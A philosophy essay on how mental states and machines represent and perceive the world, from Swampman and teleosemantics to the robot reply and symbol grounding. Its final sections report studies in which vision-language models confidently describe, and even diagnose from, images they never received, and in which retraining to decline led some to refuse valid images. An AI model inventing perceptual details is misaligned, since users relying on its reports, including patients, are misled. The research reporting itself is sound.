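In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp forming, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. Swampman, as he called it, talks to Davidson's friends, and nobody notices the difference. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so by the usual definition nothing in it has a function. According to standard teleosemantics, it therefore has no beliefs, and its states are not about anything.

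The robot frog could have a double too, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights that training gave the original. The two robots would catch flies equally well, but only the trained one would have a detector that represents anything. This conflicts with Chalmers's view that a system with the same causal organisation as a believer has the same beliefs in a suitable environment. It also means that an engineer would need a network's training records, as well as the network itself, to tell whether it has representations.

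Millikan and Neander reply that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about Swampman. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, such water is impossible. Having content may similarly depend on history, which we can't see. Being someone's daughter depends on history, since a chance duplicate of Davidson's daughter would not be his daughter, but this doesn't show that thinking does too. Swampman may also be conscious, and if it experiences red, something presumably seems red to it, which already sounds like a state with content.

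David Papineau argues instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman can't refute it. Peter Schulte objects that if something could have content without a history of selection, then content can't simply be a product of such a history. Other philosophers change the definition of a function. Bence Nanay, for example, says that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so a newly formed duplicate's traits can have functions at once. Shea still appeals to history but allows it to be short, because he thinks a system's own past survival can give it functions. On his account, Swampman could start with no representations and acquire some after its behaviour had kept it alive.

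I find Shea's compromise more plausible than the original verdict, though it still implies that two physically identical systems can differ in whether their states mean anything. This follows from explaining error by what a state is supposed to do. A theory without such a standard avoids the Swampman problem but needs another way to explain how the frog was wrong about the pellet.

### Three rooms in a row

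A floor plan represents a house by arranging its parts as the rooms are arranged, and perhaps an internal state can represent something in the same way. Suppose the robot moves into a flat where doors connect the kitchen to the hall and the hall to the bedroom, but not the kitchen to the bedroom. The robot's memory contains three states, k, h and b, with links between k and h and between h and b. The links have the same pattern as the doors, so on a structural theory the states represent the rooms.

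In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that applies to any such theory. He was replying to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our experience. We can define a relation that holds between a spoon and the Eiffel Tower, and between the tower and the moon, but not between the moon and the spoon. Under that relation, these objects have the same structure as the three rooms. Any three objects would do, because in logic a relation can be just a list of pairs. So saying that some relation gives three objects this structure tells us only that there are three of them. Putnam's argument about the warming rock relied on the same freedom, but with a list of labels instead of a list of pairs.

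Shea gives the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which under some scheme of matching already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The British still went to enormous trouble to survey the country. The Survey of India produced a map on which distances that a reader can easily see correspond to distances that mattered to the government.

Shea turns this difference into two requirements. The system's own processing must respond to the relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks. The correspondence gives the states content only if it also helps explain how the system performs those tasks. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and its charger is in the bedroom. Before moving, it follows the links from k through h to b, then sets off through the hall. If an engineer adds a link from k to b,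 the robot drives into the kitchen wall. The robot's planning depends on these links, whereas nothing depends on the listed relation between the spoon and the moon.

The match alone doesn't determine which room each state stands for. A row has the same structure in both directions, so k could just as well stand for the bedroom and b for the kitchen. Shea discusses the place cells that rats use to find their way. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular location, and that correlation determines which place the cell represents. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another, and these connections represent which places are close together. In the robot, k would stand for the kitchen if it became active whenever the camera showed the kitchen.

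Even an orderly set of signals may not represent things by its structure. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the way to nectar, and it changes systematically with the nectar's direction. But Shea notes that a bee follows one dance at a time and doesn't use the relations between dances. He concludes that the dance carries information about the nectar without being a structural representation.

This answers Newman's objection, but it relies on success at tasks, which Shea explains through selection, learning, survival or design. An account that adds structure therefore still faces the questions about function that teleosemantics raises, though it gives states a way to represent how things are related, which the frog's detector can't do.

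### Keeping track of a hidden fly

The frog's detector stops responding when the fly disappears behind a leaf. Suppose the robot instead keeps updating its estimate of the fly's position. It has seen the fly moving at 10 cm a second towards a leaf 20 cm wide, so it aims at the far edge of the leaf two seconds after the fly disappears. During those two seconds, the fly has no effect on the robot, but the robot's estimate is still about the fly, and it will be wrong if the fly has landed.

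In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith held that representation begins with this ability. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* collects his examples, including an imaginary "super-sunflower". In popular belief, an ordinary sunflower turns with the sun and stops when a tree blocks the light. The super-sunflower keeps turning at a quarter of a degree a minute, so after forty minutes behind a redwood it has turned 10° and roughly faces the sun when it reappears.

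In one of Smith's other examples, which are real, a computer stores a string of 32 binary digits with a code that records how many of them are 1s, say nineteen. If a cosmic ray flips a digit, the count no longer matches the code, and the computer can detect the error. This works only because the code stays the same when the string changes by accident. The code could never reveal a mistake if it always changed with the string, and it would be useless if it changed at random. Smith's "middle distance" lies between these extremes. Dretske required certainty, which is the tighter connection, and this may be why he found it so hard to leave room for error.

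Tracking without contact is a useful but weak test. A clock in a sealed room also keeps pace with the sun, but we would need more than that to say it represents the sun on its own. Smith thought his examples fell short of full intentionality, which requires a much richer pattern of losing and regaining contact with an object.

### Does the state do any representational work?

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks what a state must do to justify calling it a representation. A detector that fires in response to a fly and triggers a frog's tongue is a link in a causal chain. A gun's firing pin is too, since it moves when someone pulls the trigger and then sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. We can explain the detector's place in the chain by saying that it responds to flies, and Ramsey doubts that calling it a representation explains anything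 more.

The robot's map of the flat meets Ramsey's demand much better. The robot uses its internal states to plan a route before it moves, and it succeeds because those states stand in for the rooms. Ramsey accepts structural representations for this kind of reason. His challenge is most effective against theories that explain what a state represents but assume that it represents something. A firing pin can malfunction, so a defender of teleosemantics can't answer him just by pointing out that the detector can malfunction and mislead the frog. We would still need a reason to call the detector's failure a false representation and the firing pin's simply a breakdown.

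Shea treats both questions together. He normally requires a system to produce its results in response to a range of inputs and in various conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light just about does. Some critics think this requirement is too permissive. Ramsey could reasonably ask what the light sensor adds if it merely gives the plant another trigger.

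### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan distrusts the search for one correct content. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she says that the available informational and teleological theories don't pick out content as fine-grained and determinate as we suppose mental representations have. Her distinction between what a device computes and the "gloss" theorists put on it applies well to the frog. The frog's detector takes in patterns of light and produces a rate of firing. A biologist explaining how frogs feed may say that the detector represents food, while one studying the retina may say that it represents small dark shapes. On Egan's view, they need not be disagreeing, because each description suits a different explanation.

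The gloss isn't arbitrary, since calling the firing a representation of the moon would explain nothing the frog does. This is an attractive way to end the argument over flies and food, but it can't fully explain intentionality, because the biologists' own thoughts are about frogs. If those thoughts also had content only as a gloss, another theorist would have to supply it, and we would need to explain what made that theorist's thoughts about anything. So Egan's view works best for states like the detector's firing, alongside some other account of human thought.

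### What the theories ask of a machine

Philosophers designed most of these theories for animals, but they have begun to apply them to trained networks. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network that gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to assess political affiliation or favourite films. On their view, the network's causal history helps explain why "550" is about creditworthiness. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models also have the right kind of history.

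The theories ask for different things, so the robot frog can meet one and fail another:

| Theory | What it asks of a machine | Does the robot frog qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske, 1981) | A state that guarantees its object under specified background conditions | Not for "fly", as long as pellets can set off the detector |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Other causes of the state depend on one cause, which doesn't depend on them | Probably not for "fly", because dark pellets would still work without flies |
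| Teleosemantics (Millikan, Neander) | A history of selection or learning that gives the state or its mechanism a function | Yes, if training counts, though "fly" may not be the content |
| Structure put to use (Shea) | Relations among states that match relations in the world and help explain success | The detector doesn't, but the map of the rooms can |
| Tracking without contact (Smith) | States that stay coordinated with an object after it stops affecting them | Only in a simple way, when it follows the hidden fly |
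| Representational work (Ramsey) | States that stand in for something, and do more than pass on a cause | The detector doesn't, but the map does |
| Content as a gloss (Egan) | A computation, and a description of its states that helps explain what the machine does | Yes, wherever such a description is useful |

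## How is perception about the world?

A theory that explains why a frog's internal state is about flies doesn't explain how seeing a fly differs from thinking of one. Suppose a buyer stands on plot 7 reading the plan of a house, then looks up and sees the house. The plan and her experience are both about the house, but in different ways.

When she reads the plan, she sees a sheet of paper and has to work out from its lines what the house is like. When she looks up, the house itself seems to be in front of her. What she sees also depends on how the house is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) gives the example of a churchyard covered in snow. In midwinter we can think of it as it is in spring, but we can't see it that way until the snow has gone. Similarly, if the house is demolished, the plan will still represent its walls, but nobody will be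 able to see them.

Her view of the house also contains more detail than she could put into words, such as the exact shade of each brick. The view changes as she moves. When she steps to the left, the side wall comes into view and the door frame hides part of the hall. If she turns the plan round, the paper looks different, but the plan still represents the same rooms.

These features don't always occur together. A security camera can show a guard the house in detail as it is now, though he has only a screen in front of him. In a hallucination, a house may seem to be present when there is none. Accounts of perception differ over which feature is basic and whether representation can explain it.

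### Meaning a house and having it there

Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's and the founder of phenomenology, started from the way the object seems present. In his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), he distinguished merely meaning a thing from having it present. If the buyer thinks on the train about the red front door, her thought is about the door, but Husserl would call it empty because the door does not appear to her. When she arrives and sees the door, her experience fulfils the thought by giving her the same door "in person". If the door turns out to be green, her experience disappoints the thought.

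Even when she sees the house in person, she sees it from only one side. Husserl held that her experience of the front also includes empty expectations about the back, which walking round the house can fulfil or disappoint. On his account, this is why she sees a house rather than a flat façade, and why she keeps seeing the same house as her view changes.

Seeing something in a picture differs from seeing it directly. Husserl discussed Dürer's engraving *Knight, Death and the Devil* and distinguished the printed sheet, the small grey knight that appears in it, and the flesh-and-blood knight it depicts. Only the sheet is physically present to the viewer, who sees the small grey figure in it and takes that figure to stand for a man who isn't there. A plan relies more on conventional signs, but its reader also has the paper in front of her and not the house.

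Husserl used this analysis to reject the idea that we see things through pictures in the mind. A picture depicts something only for a viewer who takes it as a picture, and to do that she must first be aware of it. If seeing a house required an inner picture, seeing that picture would require another one, and so on. His argument refutes theories that put a viewer inside the head, but it leaves open whether the brain uses representations that nobody looks at.

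### Searle's station wagon

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle explained perception in terms of conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must be the case for a mental state to be correct or successful. He introduced them by comparing mental states with statements, promises and other speech acts. Klawitter, in *Intentionality of perception*, points out that the comparison was only a teaching device, because Searle thought language gets its intentionality from minds.

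Searle's main example is seeing a yellow station wagon. According to Anar Jafarov, he held that the content of this experience is that there is a yellow station wagon there, and not merely a yellow station wagon. A belief could have the same content, but Searle thought that a visual experience also requires its object to cause it. If we call one particular experience E, then E is satisfied if and only if

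1. there is a yellow station wagon there, and
2. the fact that there is a yellow station wagon there is causing E.

Suppose a surgeon stimulates a woman's brain and gives her a visual experience of a yellow station wagon, and by coincidence there is one parked in front of her. If she believes that a station wagon is there, her belief is true, since its truth doesn't depend on what caused the belief. But her experience is not satisfied, because the car didn't cause it. Searle called this feature causal self-reference, because the experience's conditions of satisfaction refer to the experience itself, requiring that its object cause it. He said that such experiences present their objects, whereas beliefs only represent theirs, although he still counted presentation as a kind of representation.

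One objection is that a baby can see a car without thinking about her own experiences or what causes them. Searle answered that a perceiver needn't think about the causal condition or be able to state it. Fukui (1999), in *Perception, Intentionality and Self-Reference*, argues that Searle failed to separate an experience's content from its conditions of satisfaction. A cheque, for example, is valid only if the account holder signed it, although the wording on the cheque needn't mention this. Similarly, an experience of a car may be satisfied only if the car caused it, even if the experience doesn't represent itself or its cause.

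The second condition is also too weak. Suppose the station wagon hits a power line, and the shock makes the woman hallucinate a yellow station wagon exactly where the real one is. Both conditions hold, but she doesn't see the car. A causal account must therefore require the car to cause the experience in the right way, and it's hard to say what the right way is without mentioning seeing.

Searle later tried to explain how the character of an experience determines what would satisfy it. According to an article on OUPblog, part of being red is being able to cause the kind of experience we have when we see red, and we see higher-level features, such as that a car is ours, by seeing its colour and shape. The first claim is more plausible for colour than for shape, since a wheel would be round even if no one had ever seen it.

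### Dretske's cup of coffee

Dretske (1981) was more interested in the detail that perception provides. In *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from his book, he compares two ways of letting someone know that a cup has coffee in it. If he says "The cup has coffee in it", his listener learns nothing more specific about the cup. If he shows her a photograph, she also learns roughly how full the cup is, and its shape, size and colour.

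Dretske says that the sentence carries the information in digital form and the photograph carries it in analog form. A signal carries in digital form the information that the cup has coffee in it if it carries no information about the cup beyond what this fact already includes. If it carries more, the form is analog. This differs from the usual distinction between discrete and continuous signals. A photograph stored on a phone as 0s and 1s still carries the information about the coffee in Dretske's analog form, because it also shows how much coffee there is.

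Dretske thinks perception delivers information in analog form, and that recognising or believing something means converting part of that information into digital form. He illustrates this with a car whose speedometer registers 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph. A second device plays one of four tones to show a learner which gear to use, and the third tone covers 25 to 49 mph. If all speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. At 43 mph the third tone sounds, which narrows the 100 possibilities to 25 and carries only 2 bits. The conversion loses the exact speed, but it gives 32 and 43 mph the same tone, and a system has to treat different inputs as the same to classify anything.

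Someone looking at a crowded playground can lose information in a similar way. She may see 27 children and believe only that there are more than a dozen. Dretske infers that her experience contained the exact number, because she saw each child. This is correct on his definition of information, since a signal that registers each of 27 children also carries the information that there are 27. But it doesn't follow that the scene looked to her as if it had 27 children rather than 26.

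Dretske also cites experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. People saw nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only three or four. But a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared affected which ones they could name. So information about more letters than they could name must have lasted until the marker appeared.

A photograph has plenty of detail too, but it doesn't see anything. Dretske therefore adds that a sensory state counts as an experience only if its function is to supply information to something that can turn it into knowledge or belief: "a system that cannot know cannot see". A child who hasn't learned what daffodils are can still see one, but she must be capable of knowing some things.

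### A wall at four metres and at eight

The American philosopher Tyler Burge thinks perception begins when a creature can separate the properties of objects from the stimulation those objects cause. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he bases this view on perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while sensory stimulation changes. Examples in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book include seeing an object as the same colour in different light, and as the same shape from the front and from an angle.

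Constancy of size can be worked out with a wall. If a wall has length s, and the buyer looks straight at its middle from a distance d, it takes up a visual angle θ at her eye, where

θ = 2 arctan(s / 2d).

| Length of wall | Distance | Visual angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 m | 28.1° |
| 2 m | 8 m | 14.3° |
| 1 m | 4 m | 14.3° |

When the buyer steps back from 4 m to 8 m, the angle falls by about half, but the wall doesn't look half as long. A system that responded only to the angle would treat the long wall at 8 m and the short wall at 4 m as the same. To tell them apart, it needs information about distance, or some substitute such as the size of the bricks. It can then calculate the length s from the distance d and the angle θ using s = 2d tan(θ/2), which gives 2 × 8 × 0.125 = 2 m for the long wall. Burge supposes only that the buyer's visual system responds to length in a way that allows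 for distance, not that she does this calculation.

Perception of the wall can also be wrong. If her visual system treats the 2 m wall as 4 m away when it is really 8 m away, the wall will look 1 m long. This error is about the wall, since the angle at her eye is 14.3° either way. Constancy is therefore a reason to say that her visual state is about the wall rather than the light, which is hard to explain with the causal theories of content.

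She can still notice that a wall takes up less of her view from further away. Burge and Burge (2022) defend the standard view in vision science that some properties we see, such as the angle at which a surface faces us, depend on our viewpoint. These properties are relations between the object and the viewer, and seeing them doesn't require seeing the image on the retina.

Burge denies that a useful response to a stimulus is enough for representation. The *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains that he thinks representation doesn't reduce to reliable causes, information or even biological functions. For example, some ocean bacteria have magnets that help them by steering them towards mud, but Burge thinks we can explain what the magnets do without saying that they represent anything.

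But constancy may be too easy to achieve. A good kitchen scale corrects for the temperature of its sensor, so 200 g of flour gives the same reading in a warm room and a cold one, yet nobody thinks the scale perceives flour. Burge can reply that a whole individual perceives, not a component that merely corrects its own readings, but then constancy alone doesn't mark where perception begins. *Burge on perception and sensation* (2016) also argues that Burge fails to establish the difference he needs between perceptual and merely sensory states.

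### Seeing without representing

Naive realists think that seeing a house is a relation to the house itself, which is part of the experience and not just its cause. Many of them add that this relation involves no representation. Charles Travis, for example, argues that our senses simply bring our surroundings into view, and that we make mistakes only when we judge what is there. For naive realists, the house seems present when the buyer sees it because it is present in her experience. The house looks different as she walks because, as John Campbell puts it, seeing relates a person to an object from a standpoint.

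Naive realists can also explain some illusions without saying that experience misrepresents anything. For example, a white piece of chalk looks red under red light. Bill Brewer explains that in this light the chalk is visually similar to ordinary red chalk. The viewer sees the white chalk, and if she makes a mistake, it is in judging that it is red.

Hallucinations are a more serious problem. Suppose the buyer could have a hallucination of a house that she couldn't tell apart from seeing one, however carefully she reflected on it. The argument from hallucination then runs:

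1. When she hallucinates a house, no house is part of her experience.
2. The same account of experience must apply when she sees a house as when she hallucinates one.
3. So no house is part of her experience even when she sees one.

Those who explain experience by representation can accept all three steps, since something can represent a house even if no house is there. They can still say that she sees the house directly, because her experience represents it without representing anything else first, and the house causes the experience in the right way.

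Naive realists usually reject the second step, which makes them disjunctivists, who hold that seeing a house and hallucinating one are different kinds of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) traces the name to J. M. Hinton, who treated "I seem to see a house" as meaning roughly "Either I see a house or I'm having that illusion." The statement can be true in both cases without describing an event that they share. Two things of different kinds can also be indistinguishable, like a banknote and a perfect forgery.

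Howard Robinson objected that a scientist could cause a hallucination by putting the brain into exactly the state it is in when someone sees a house. If the immediate cause is the same, he argued, the experience must be of the same kind. M. G. F. Martin replies that the house is a constituent of seeing it, and reproducing the brain state doesn't supply the missing house. Similarly, sending your arm the nerve signals involved in a handshake won't produce a handshake when you are alone, because a handshake requires another person.

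But your arm would make much the same movement in both cases, and a second version of the objection is similar. If the brain state is enough to produce a hallucination, then the event that occurs in the hallucination also occurs when the buyer sees the house. That event already explains why she seems to see a house, so the real house appears to add nothing to the explanation. Martin answers that this hallucination has no character of its own except that she can't distinguish it, by reflection, from seeing a house. We have to explain it by reference to seeing, so it can't replace seeing in the explanation.

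Many philosophers find this unsatisfying. Susanna Siegel points out that a dog can't reflect on its experiences, so we can't explain a dog's hallucination by what it would fail to discover through reflection. Scott Sturgeon notes that people duck whether they see a rock flying at them or hallucinate one, and the simplest explanation is that the two experiences have something in common. Burge argues that denying any common state is incompatible with vision science. Naive realism explains well why a house we see seems present, but so far it has no equally good explanation of why a hallucinated house does.

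### What a perceiver would need

Husserl and Searle set different conditions for saying that a dog sees a garden wall. For Husserl, the wall must appear to the dog in person, and the dog must have expectations about the wall's hidden side that running round it could fulfil or disappoint. Searle requires the dog to have a visual experience that is satisfied only if the wall is there and causes the experience. Neither requires the dog to describe any of this.

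For a dog to perceive a wall, Dretske requires that its sensory state carry more information about the wall than the dog uses, and that the dog be able to turn some of that information into knowledge or belief. Burge requires that the dog itself be able to represent a property of the wall, such as its size or shape, as the same while the stimulation of its senses changes. He doesn't require belief. For a naive realist, a real wall has to be part of the dog's conscious experience, so no state of the dog's brain could be enough.

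An animal could meet one of these conditions but not another. If a dog could keep track of a wall's length from any distance but had no conscious experience, it could meet Burge's condition, but Searle and the naive realists would deny that it sees the wall in their sense. Who is right depends partly on whether a state can be about something without being conscious.

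## Can a machine with sensors perceive?

When a dog sees a garden wall, light from the wall reaches its eyes. The man in Searle's Chinese Room has no such contact with the hamburgers in his stories, only with pieces of paper. One answer to Searle is therefore to give the computer what the room lacks, such as a camera and limbs.

### The robot reply

Searle called this answer the robot reply and credited it to people at Yale. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see through a television camera and use its arms and legs to walk about and hammer nails. They agreed with him that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what "hamburger" means. But most of us learned what hamburgers are by seeing or eating them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a robot might learn in a similar way. Its symbol for hamburgers would then be about them because of its causal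 connections with them, whatever its programmers had in mind.

Searle first responds that appealing to sensors gives up the claim he was attacking, that running the right program is enough for understanding. If symbols also need causal connections with the outside world, the program alone isn't enough. He is right, but anyone who only wants to show that a machine could understand can accept the point, since a robot is a machine.

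Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out control the motors in the robot's legs. He does not know this, and he still matches symbols by shape, following rules written in English. He concludes that the camera only supplies more symbols, so the robot has no intentional states.

Jerry Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link. Even if that link doesn't give the symbols meaning, another kind might, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was. The man's ignorance is also weak evidence about the robot, as it was about the system when he memorised the rules. In the encyclopedia's example, the robot might answer "My old friend Shakey" if asked in Chinese what it could see, while Searle, asked the same thing in English over the phone, would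 complain about the same four walls.

### From light to number

Lerchner reaches a similar conclusion without putting a man in the robot, by following the signal from the sensor to the motor. Light from a wall falls on the camera and produces a voltage, which a converter turns into a whole number. If the converter covers 0 to 1 volt in steps numbered from 0 to 255, then 0.600 and 0.601 volts both become 153. An algorithm multiplies and adds many such numbers to produce new ones, which other circuits turn into movement.

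The algorithm works only in the middle of this chain, on numbers whose scale someone outside the robot has set. Lerchner compares the robot to a weather model connected to live instruments, which receives data about the atmosphere but doesn't become an atmosphere. He uses "transduction fallacy" for the mistaken belief that calculation on a sensor's output could produce a subject who experiences anything.

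One objection is that many recent robots use a single trained network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, without any symbols a person could read. Lerchner replies, as he does about neural networks in general, that the chips still work with numbers from a fixed set.

Lerchner concedes that a robot with a body solves the problem of reference, because its internal symbols can pick out things in its surroundings, such as a wall. He denies only that the robot experiences the wall. Searle denies that the robot's states are about anything, so the two arguments conflict here, although Bishop and Nasuto present them as reinforcing each other.

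### Eyes convert light too

Light doesn't reach the brain either. Cells in the retina absorb it and change voltage, and other cells turn these changes into impulses that travel along the optic nerve. Suppose Searle sat inside a dog's skull and received a strip of paper with a mark for every impulse. He wouldn't know that the marks came from an eye, yet the dog would still see the wall. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, argued similarly that the chemicals brain cells exchange mean nothing in themselves, so Searle's reasoning seems to imply that people understand nothing.

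Lerchner could say that impulses aren't numbers and that nobody calibrated the retina. But the eye also loses detail, since two slightly different brightnesses can produce the same number of impulses. And, as with Dennett's robot, an engineer's part in making the converter doesn't settle whether its output is about the wall. Lerchner answers that an organism has experience because of its particular physical make-up, which its metabolism maintains. That would be a difference between a dog and a robot, but it comes from his theory of experience, and tracing the signal through the camera gives it no further support.

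Bishop and Nasuto again appeal to an organism's stake in its own survival. Food matters to a hungry dog, whereas an engineer decides what counts as success for a robot. They call machines with sensors and motors attached to a controller "tin-can robots".

Bishop and Nasuto support this with a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by living rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of understanding or independent agency, and conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the organisation of a whole living body. But the neurons lacked both the organisation of a rat's brain and that of a rat's body. Someone who thinks minds depend on causal organisation would have expected the same result, so the experiment can't show which absence explains it.

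Having something at stake helps to explain why a dog cares about what it sees, but it's less clear why the dog would need a stake to see at all. Hunger, for example, has no obvious part in the perceptual constancy that Burge requires.

### Harnad's dictionary

If converting light into signals does not rule out perception, then whether a machine perceives depends on what it does with the signals. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each character she looks up leads only to more characters. She might eventually succeed if she already speaks another language, as people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own languages and their knowledge of the world. But Harnad thinks the task is impossible if Chinese is to be her first language.

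A program made only of symbols is like the second learner. The symbol grounding problem is how its symbols could have meanings that belong to the system itself when they are defined only by other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Harnad raised the problem only for symbolic AI, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks. They add that Harnad, unlike Searle, was hopeful that the problem could be solved.

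Stevan Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses rather than connecting a camera to a finished system of symbols. Working out which objects each symbol refers to is most of the problem, and if every dictionary entry already had the right connection to the world, nobody would need the definitions.

Harnad's system would first form iconic representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors. By laying one copy over another, it could judge how alike two horses look. But it couldn't identify a horse this way, because horses cast countless shapes that blend into those of donkeys and mules. For that it would need categorical representations, which keep only the features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples. The system could then attach the name "horse"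 to one category and "stripes" to another, and define a zebra as a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this definition, because she already connects "horse" and "stripes" with things she has seen.

Harnad counts a system's meanings as its own when it can combine its symbols in statements and can identify and describe the things they stand for. A network that only produces "horse" whenever it receives a picture of one doesn't meet this standard. Its response is reliable, but it hasn't stated that there is a horse, because it can't combine the name with others in statements. Harnad added that even meeting the standard wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning.

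What a network's learned features detect depends on its training examples. A network that only has to separate horses from cars can do so by detecting legs, and it will then classify a donkey as a horse. This raises the disjunction problem again, since the network could have misidentified the donkey or correctly detected a thing with legs. Harnad treats learned features as provisional, since the network would have to improve them to handle harder examples. That is sensible engineering, but it doesn't settle what the network's response meant before it was shown a donkey.

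Harnad wanted names to grow out of sensory categories. Many vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are built in the reverse order. The language model has usually learned from an enormous amount of text before it receives any pictures. Engineers then add an encoder that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and another component that converts these into a form the language model can process alongside the words of a question. Because the language model already uses the names fluently, it may be able to answer a question about a picture from the wording of the question alone.

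### Do vision networks show constancies?

An experimenter could test a model for size constancy with the walls from the earlier example. She could photograph the 2 m wall from 4 m and 8 m away, and the 1 m wall from 4 m away, then, for each picture, ask the model how long the wall is. A model with size constancy would answer 2 m, 2 m and 1 m.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran 236 experiments on 155 models. They adapted classic tests of colour, size and shape constancy, using single pictures and videos, and added new tasks set in everyday scenes. Performance varied considerably across the three kinds of constancy, and results for shape differed clearly from those for colour and size. Success with one kind is therefore a poor predictor of success with the others, at least in models available by early 2025.

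Such tests are hard to interpret when the questions are asked in words. If an experimenter shows a model a dinner plate from the side and asks what shape it really is, the model can answer "round" because plates usually are. A white wall under red light raises the same problem if most walls in the training data were white. The experimenter also needs to test an oval plate and ask the same questions without any picture.

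### Questions about pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine and science, but removed the images without telling the models. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning the missing image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models produced them for 90–100% of the questions.

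The descriptions could be very specific, down to the characters on a car's number plate. In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin, but gave it no images. They repeated each request 200 times. Some answers were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

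Asadi and colleagues also tested models on standard benchmarks without the pictures. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, so a model that falls from 60% to 45% keeps 75% of its score. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their scores on average across six benchmarks. Part of this is luck, because random guessing on questions with four options gets 25% right, which is 42% of a score of 60%.

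Hidden clues in the questions can account for much more. The same researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat every leading image model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can see X-rays.

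A good score without pictures doesn't show that a model ignores pictures when it has them. A radiologist could also answer many of the questions without the images, because some conditions are far more common than others, but she would know that she was guessing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that being told to guess makes a model more cautious. Whatever the reason, a confident visual description from one of these models is poor evidence that an image caused it.

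These figures don't cover the newer models that all three companies have since released. Later research has applied the same idea to other systems. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model used the image. It then examines whether the difference can be read from the model's internal states.

### Why ignoring a picture costs so little

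Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. In training, a model that makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image does worse than the best model by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?" and 95 bananas in every 100 are yellow while the rest are green. The question alone leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the picture removes all of it, so ignoring the picture costs 0.29 bits per question. If half the bananas were green, it would cost a full bit. Training therefore does little to discourage a model from ignoring pictures when the answers are easy to predict.

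Training examples also normally come with the right picture, so training doesn't correct a model for answering when the picture is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely picture for that question. This could explain the imaginary diseases, because medical images are often collected when they show something noteworthy.

The researchers tested ten models whose weights they could retrain, so the leading commercial systems were left out. The ten included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B, InternVL3-8B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers supplied the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. Before retraining, the models gave mirage answers to 45–88% of the questions with a black or wrong image. The researchers then trained the models to refuse when given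 such images, and the rate fell to 3–18%.

Most of the remaining mistakes involved wrong images from the same field, such as someone else's chest X-ray. Retraining also made the models refuse some questions about correct images, at rates between 3.5% and 25% in four training runs of one model.

### When the image does make a difference

The retrained models are some of the best evidence that these systems can use an image. The question is the same in all four versions, so a model that answers with the right picture and refuses with the others must be responding to the picture. A crude check would be enough to reject an invoice when the question is about a lung. Rejecting the wrong X-ray requires a more detailed check, and the models still made most of their errors there.

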